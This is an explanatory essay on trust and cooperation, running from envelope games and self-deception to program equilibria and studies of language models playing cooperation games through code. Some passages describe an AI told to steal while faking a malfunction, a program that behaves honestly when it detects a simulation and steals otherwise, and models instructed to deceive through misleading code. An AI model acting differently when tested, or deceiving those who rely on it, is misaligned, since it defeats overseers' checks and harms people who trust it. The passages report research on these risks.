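| Look, always cooperate | 1 | 10 |
| Look, cooperate only if temptation is low | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Always defect | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If he doesn't mind her looking, she does best to open every envelope and defect when she finds a 30. If he gains 1 each time she cooperates and loses 10 each time she defects, he then loses about 0.5 on average from the whole relationship and would be better off avoiding her. If he leaves as soon as she looks, she does best to keep the envelope closed and cooperate, and they both get 10.

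In general, cooperating without looking is stable when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × *c*ₗ + (1 − *p*) × *c*ₕ.

Here that means 10 ≥ 4.8, because someone who doesn't look has to resist only the average temptation. Someone who looks has to resist the largest one, which requires *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ, and that condition fails because 10 is less than 30. When the value of the relationship lies between the average temptation and the largest, a partner can rely only on people who don't look. He has no need to worry about someone who looks if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation, or if a betrayal would do him little harm.

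In simulations where the more successful strategies spread, some populations came to cooperate without looking, and others ended up all defecting. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (2015) sets out when the same behavior can arise in a single meeting. In that game, the partner first sees whether the player looks, then decides whether to give her the chance to cooperate. This makes the game more like the hitchhiker's situation.

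This model requires only that nobody can look at the costs while appearing not to. It does not need Frank's assumption that people in love today will still be committed tomorrow. People who deliberate ask questions and take longer to respond, their pupils widen, and their hearts beat faster. Asking for external binding can therefore count against a person. Hoffman and colleagues mention that suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship, because it shows that someone has been thinking about the costs of staying.

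*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on whether people avoid calculating in order to seem trustworthy. In one, participants could check what cooperating would cost before they decided. In the other, the researchers timed how long participants thought about the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who cooperated without calculating were trusted more than those who calculated first, and they were in fact more trustworthy.

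In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first experiment with 1,306 pairs of people online. One member of each pair had 10 pence and could give up some of it to help the victim of a cheat. She knew helping would cost between 0 and 10 pence, and she could check the exact amount, which was always 5. Her partner then decided how much of his own 10 pence to entrust to her. The researchers tripled whatever he sent, and she chose how much to give back.

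Helpers who had not checked the cost again proved more trustworthy, but the evidence that partners trusted them more was mixed. When participants could pay to punish the cheat instead, not checking was not a sign that a punisher was trustworthy. FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, reports on its page *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* that another attempt to replicate Jordan and colleagues' work, by Holzmeister and others in 2024, failed. A judge should therefore give this sign only modest weight for now.

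A judge could also misread hesitation. *Eye Gaze Patterns of Decision Process in Prosocial Behavior* tracked people's eyes as they studied the payoffs of a game. On average, cooperators looked back at payoffs they had already seen 1.18 times, and defectors only 0.38 times. An observer who took every second look as a sign of selfish calculation would have suspected the cooperators more than the defectors. Some people who hesitate may be thinking about how their choice will affect the other person.

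A performer can leave the envelope closed when someone is watching, and Jordan and colleagues' participants did this more often when observed. In Engeler and Raihani's game, helping blindly cost 5 pence and could bring the helper up to 30 pence from a partner who trusted her with everything. The test also does little to help the driver, because the traveler already knows that the fare is $100. She can still refrain from asking how long he will wait outside the bank and whether it has a back door.

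### Sincere in the desert, gone in town

The performers considered so far know their own plans, but a traveler may sincerely expect to pay and then find at the cash machine that she no longer wants to.

Trivers later argued that natural selection could favor self-deception, and that people deceive themselves partly because it makes them better at deceiving others. The strain of lying cannot give away someone who believes her own story.

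If the theory is right, people who stand to gain by convincing others that they did well at a task should become overconfident about their own results, even in private estimates. People whose confidence rises for some other reason should also become more persuasive.

It may be even easier for people to deceive themselves about what they will do later. While her life depends on sounding as if she will pay, a traveler in the desert has a strong motive to believe that she will, and nothing has happened yet at the cash machine to prove her wrong.

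Better lie detection would not catch her, because she believes what she says. Suppose that of every 100 travelers, 50 will pay, 30 are lying, and 20 sincerely expect to pay but won't. A perfect lie detector would rule out the 30 liars and pass the other 70, of whom 50, or 71%, will pay. Its likelihood ratio would be 2.5, the highest that lie detection can reach with this mix of people. That is enough for the driver, but not for the farmer's neighbor, who needs 90%.

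The ratio may also fall over time. If drivers use lie detectors, liars stay in the desert, while people who can make themselves believe their own promises get rides. If all 50 unreliable travelers learned to do this, every traveler would pass and the driver would be back at 50%.

To catch such people, a judge has to look beyond the moment of the promise. The traveler's refusal to count the cost isn't much help, because she can still count it later. In the envelope game, the player cooperates or defects straight after deciding whether to look. But the traveler can put the $100 out of her mind in the desert and think of nothing else on the road into town, when the driver has already done his part.

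A small test works better here if it includes a delay. The neighbor could lend the farmer a ladder and ask her to return it in a month, when she no longer needs it and her gratitude has had time to fade. Her record helps most, if it shows both what she promised and what she then did. The judge should get it from other people, since someone who deceives herself about her next promise may also misremember how well she kept earlier ones. A driver who learned from a hitchhiker's creditors that she had paid seven of her last ten debts could stop for her without looking at her face.

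## When agents can read or run each other's programs

Even a traveler who had deceived herself could not fool a driver who could simulate her at the cash machine. Nobody can simulate a person this way, but anyone with a copy of a computer program can read or run it.

Game theorists study this possibility with program games, in which each player submits a program that chooses for her whether to cooperate. Each program receives the other's source code (the text a programmer writes) before acting. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 6 for an exploiter and 0 for the victim. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only her own program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its formal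 version to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.

### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it earn 4 each. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

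The same method can support unequal outcomes. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time, the other submits one that always cooperates, and each program defects if the other's text is not what it expects. The first player earns 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 and the second earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the second player changed her program, the first player's program would defect and she would get at most 2. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can give players any payoffs they could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold her to.

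These equilibria are very brittle. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that an extra space in one program is enough to break them. Cooperation also fails if one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who want to cooperate therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

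Checking for a smaller sign in the code is more forgiving but easy to abuse. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway, so it signaled a disposition to cooperate that it didn't have.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do, however that program is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it as long as its logic is sound.

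When two such programs meet, they cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. This outcome is harder to foresee, because each program needs a proof about the other, whose behavior depends on finding a proof about the first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% guessed incorrectly that the searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect.

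The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. A consistent system cannot prove for every statement that it is true if provable, so the theorem does not make everything provable.

Now let the statement be "both programs will cooperate". If this statement has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The code alone is enough to prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem the statement itself is provable. The programs therefore find a proof and cooperate.

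The proof behind the theorem avoids circularity by using a sentence about itself, which Critch and colleagues word as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the programs could verify this sentence, they could also verify that they will cooperate, and so they would cooperate. This is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true. This argument can be written out as a formal verification, which the programs can find.

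The first version of this program, from 2014, had no limit on the length of its proofs. Critch later proved a version of the theorem for programs that stop searching at a fixed length. The two programs may have different limits, but both must be high enough.

### Full transparency and mutual defection

Critch and colleagues compare the program that requires a proof of cooperation with one that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The second program never exploits a cooperator, but others can exploit it if its proof search is very short. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof that the other will defect is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

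Two trusting programs, which cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, both defect if they search long enough for a proof, even though neither has any reason to defect first. This is because Löb's theorem also applies to the statement "both programs will defect". If a proof of this statement exists, both programs will find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable and they do defect. They would cooperate if their search were too short to find the proof. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other would take advantage of their cooperation also end up defecting, for the same reason.

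Critch and colleagues think that institutions, which can read each other's bylaws and inspect each other's staff, could end up defecting because each expects the other to. Two companies may be cooperating only because neither can predict the other well enough to expect a betrayal. If they open their books to each other, each may come to expect defection and defect in response. Critch and colleagues suggest that, before opening their books, such companies adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will.

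A proof-based program will defect even against a program that is certain to cooperate if the other's code is too complicated for it to prove this within its limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Searching for a proof is also slow. If a program tries every possible string of characters in order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could start with the proof they have already found and finish in a fraction of a second. One of their open problems is whether two programs written by different people could do this on an ordinary computer.

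### Cooperating after a simulation

Running a program is often easier than proving something about it, so the obvious approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. This works if one player publishes her program first and the other then writes a simple one in response. But if both players submit a program of this kind, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

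*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent acts against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates immediately. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the one it simulated, so both players' programs cooperate. With *e* at 0.05, a chain has 20 runs on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 chains have more than 100. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

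Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *k* when it faces this program. The simulation then shows cooperation with probability *k*, so Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability

*e* + (1 − *e*)*k*.

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 2 for defecting herself and another 4 if her partner cooperates. The opponent therefore earns

2(1 − *k*) + 4[*e* + (1 − *e*)*k*] = 2 + 4*e* + (2 − 4*e*)*k*.

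Whenever *e* is below one half, this rises with *k*, so full cooperation is the opponent's best reply.

| Opponent cooperates | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Half the time | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Always | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the last column, the program cooperates unconditionally so often that the opponent does best to defect. A smaller *e* reduces what defectors gain but makes the chains of simulations longer.

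Oesterheld's program treats two opponents the same if they act alike, even if their code differs. A small drawback is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 4 when it could have got 6 by defecting.

### More than two players

Oesterheld's program may never finish running when there are three players. If each run simulates both of the other players with probability 0.95, it starts 1.9 new runs on average, and those start more. A program could simulate just one player, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this fails. The first player must punish whoever defects. If she simulates the second player and sees him defect, she cannot tell whether he is cheating or punishing the third player for cheating, so she does not know which of them to punish.

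Their solution uses a list of random numbers that all the programs share. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *e*, and treats that count as the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs for each earlier round, removing numbers from the front of the list so that the simulated programs count fewer rounds than it did. The counts keep falling, so the process ends. The program can then search the whole imaginary history for which program defected first.

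With a shared list, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold her to. Cooper and colleagues also examine programs that each have only a private source of randomness. Even with two players, these sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program. But with only private randomness, programs that rely on simulation alone can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's brittle programs can, and nobody has yet worked out exactly which outcomes they can sustain.

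### Paying for a simulation

The discussion so far has assumed that simulation is free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the full $150,000 of savings and gains.

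Let *d* be the probability that Bobble has told the AI to steal. If Alice trusts it blindly, her expected gain in thousands of dollars is

25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*,

so she should hire it only if *d* is below 0.2. But Bobble gains more by stealing from anyone who trusts it. Alice expects this and leaves her money in the bank.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate what the AI will do. If she simulates the AI and hires it only if it is honest, her expected gain in thousands of dollars is 25(1 − *d*) − 7. This equals her gain from blind trust when *d* is 0.07. In one equilibrium, Bobble steals with this probability, and Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly the rest of the time. Stealing then brings Bobble an average of $150,000/6, or $25,000, the same as honesty does. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble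 $25,000, whereas both got nothing before.

Alice simulates five times in six, whatever the simulation costs, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between stealing and being honest. If the simulation is cheaper, Bobble steals less often. At a cost of *c* thousand dollars, the equilibrium chance of theft is *c*/100, so a $1,000 simulation would reduce it to 1%. Above $20,000, simulation is too expensive to help.

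Even cheap simulation does not guarantee trust. If Alice thinks the chance of theft is above 72%, she does not expect to recover the $7,000 cost of simulating Bobble, so she walks away without doing it. Bobble then gains nothing by being honest, so Alice walking away from a Bobble that would probably steal is also an equilibrium. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games where distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players.

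In other games the ability to simulate can harm the player who has it. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the simulating player's first:

| | Other goes left | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by going left whatever she does. She expects this and goes down, which gives her 2 and him 1. Now suppose he is sure that she will simulate him and choose her best reply. If he goes left, she will go down and he will get 1. If he goes right, she will go up and he will get 2. He therefore goes right, and she gets at most 1, which is less than she would have got if he had known that she could not simulate him.

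Simulation can also hurt both players when their cooperation depends on one of them keeping a secret. For example, an AI might guard a shared vault with a random password. A partner who could simulate the AI would learn the password and could empty the vault, so the AI's owner would refuse the partnership and both would lose the gains from it. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation benefits only the simulator. This is why, as Oesterheld told Filan, algorithmic trading firms do not want competitors to know how their programs work.

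### Whether the program on show is the one that runs

All these results assume that the players see each other's true programs. Critch and colleagues stipulate that the code an agent shows is a valid copy of the code it runs. In practice, an agent has to claim that it is running the program it shows, and a cheat can make the same claim just as easily. Suppose the farmer shows her neighbor a program, and he has a flawless proof that it will return his help, but he thinks that any program she might substitute would not. His confidence that he will get help then equals his confidence that she will run the program she showed him, and he still needs that confidence to be above 0.9.

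A third party that both sides trust could run the programs for them. Cooper and colleagues also mention smart contracts, programs that run on a shared network where all parties can check the code. Institutions offer looser evidence. A foreign government can read a country's constitution and watch whether officials follow it.

A program may truthfully describe its owner's plans today, but the owner may replace it later. In a program game, nobody can change a program after submitting it, so the game has external binding built in. For example, the farmer's program might control a machine that will harvest her neighbor's field. If she cannot stop it, her leaving for Florida won't affect his harvest. If she can replace the program once he has helped her, he has to predict from her character whether she will.

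Another difficulty with simulation is that a program might recognize when it is being tested. A program that cooperated in every simulation and defected in the real game would earn 6 against Oesterheld's program every time. Kovařík and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the AI cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, or cannot act on that knowledge. Without this assumption, Alice's simulations may not deter Bobble from cheating. Suppose Bobble tells the AI to behave honestly whenever it recognizes a simulation and to steal otherwise, and the AI recognizes a simulation with probability *t*. If Alice always simulates, Bobble expects to gain 150*t* from this plan, compared with 25 from honesty, so Bobble does better to cheat when *t* is above one sixth.

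Cooper and colleagues' programs give simulated programs the same kind of input as real ones, so a simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated. It receives an ordinary list of random numbers and cannot tell that entries are missing from the front. It is like Neal's participant, who cannot tell whether she is the original. A simulation would be much harder to disguise from an AI that reads its email and checks the news before it acts.

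### Disclosing only on a condition

Players may also have private information they do not want to reveal to everyone. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 for a plow and a buyer would pay up to $100. If the buyer reveals her limit first, the seller can ask for $99. If both keep their limits secret and bluff, they may fail to trade.

In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), players use devices that can make both commitments and disclosures depend on what the other side does. The buyer's program could reveal her limit only to a program that would reveal the seller's limit in return and split the difference. The buyer and seller would then trade at $80. She could keep her limit secret from a seller whose program would exploit it.

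This arrangement could also loop forever, since each program's decision to disclose depends on whether the other will. A program could avoid this by listing the exact programs it will deal with, but it would then reject others that would make the same decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead extend Oesterheld's simulation method to players with private information, including cases with more than two players. Disclosure still helps the seller little if the buyer's program reports a false limit. A buyer who would pay $100 could have her program report $70, and splitting the difference would then give her the plow for $65. The parties still need some way to check the facts, such as a bank statement or a signed valuation.

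### Language models that read and write code

Language models can read a program somewhat as a human programmer does, without proving anything about it or running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict cooperation this way. The researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

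The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time, so it did not depend on telltale words like those in the old tournament. If it was equally accurate for both kinds of program, 88% accuracy means a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with 1.48 for the students who talked face to face. A ratio of 7 would raise the driver's estimate from 0.5 to 0.88, far above his threshold but just below the neighbor's. But the task was fairly easy because the opponent never did anything unexpected. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of famous strategies, and the models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

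Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of a model called Kimi K2 write programs that played each other in pairs, for ten stages of ten rounds each. Between stages, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

The deceivers wrote more programs designed to mislead, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The researchers used the average scores to calculate which type would spread in a large population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative agents or deceivers could last. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, plain score-maximizers took over. The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less later, when they relied more on the history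 of play even though the code was still fully visible.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues express each agent's policy as ordinary code because, they note, one neural network cannot usefully read another's millions of raw parameters. The agents take turns. On each turn, o4-mini reads the other agent's program, writes a program in response, and improves it using error messages and the results of trial games.

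In one test, each agent got 11 if both chose the first option, but each lost 30 if one chose the first and the other the second. These agents could see each other's plans and reached the best joint result of 22 almost at once. Agents that could not see each other's plans might have settled for something safer. The agents also found the best result in two other games of this type. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, their results varied widely and later got worse.

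In all of these games, the agents had a common interest. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sharing code is easy to justify when nobody gains by deception. Their results show that models can coordinate through code, but the games did not test whether an agent should believe the code it receives.

### Cooperating with something similar

Many AI agents run on the same few language models, so they may decide alike even if they cannot read each other's code. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies, but an agent could respond to degrees of similarity. Suppose a player believes that if she changes her choice, her partner will change his too with probability *b* and otherwise keep it. If both currently cooperate, defecting would bring her 6(1 − *b*) + 2*b*, or 6 − 4*b*. This is less than the 4 she gets now if *b* is above one half, in which case she should keep cooperating.

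*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) proposes this model and compares it with how language models behave. A causal decision theorist would reject the reasoning behind the proposed model, because her choice does not cause her partner's. The researchers had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma after reading a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

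When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at a similarity score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before the score reached 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, and less often at higher scores. Most of the models' written reasoning was about their own payoffs, with little mention of the common good.

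But the models were poor at judging how informative a score was. The researchers told them that it came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and random coin tosses, but the source made little difference. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the coin tosses and die rolls as noise. Even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

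The researchers also measured similarity between real pairs of models. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models' answers differed so much that their similarity scores were low, and they defected nearly every time. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and cooperated often enough to obtain about 62% of the gain available from full cooperation. The higher scores helped because both models in a pair gave them. A model such as GPT 5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score, could exploit any partner that cooperated because of a high score.
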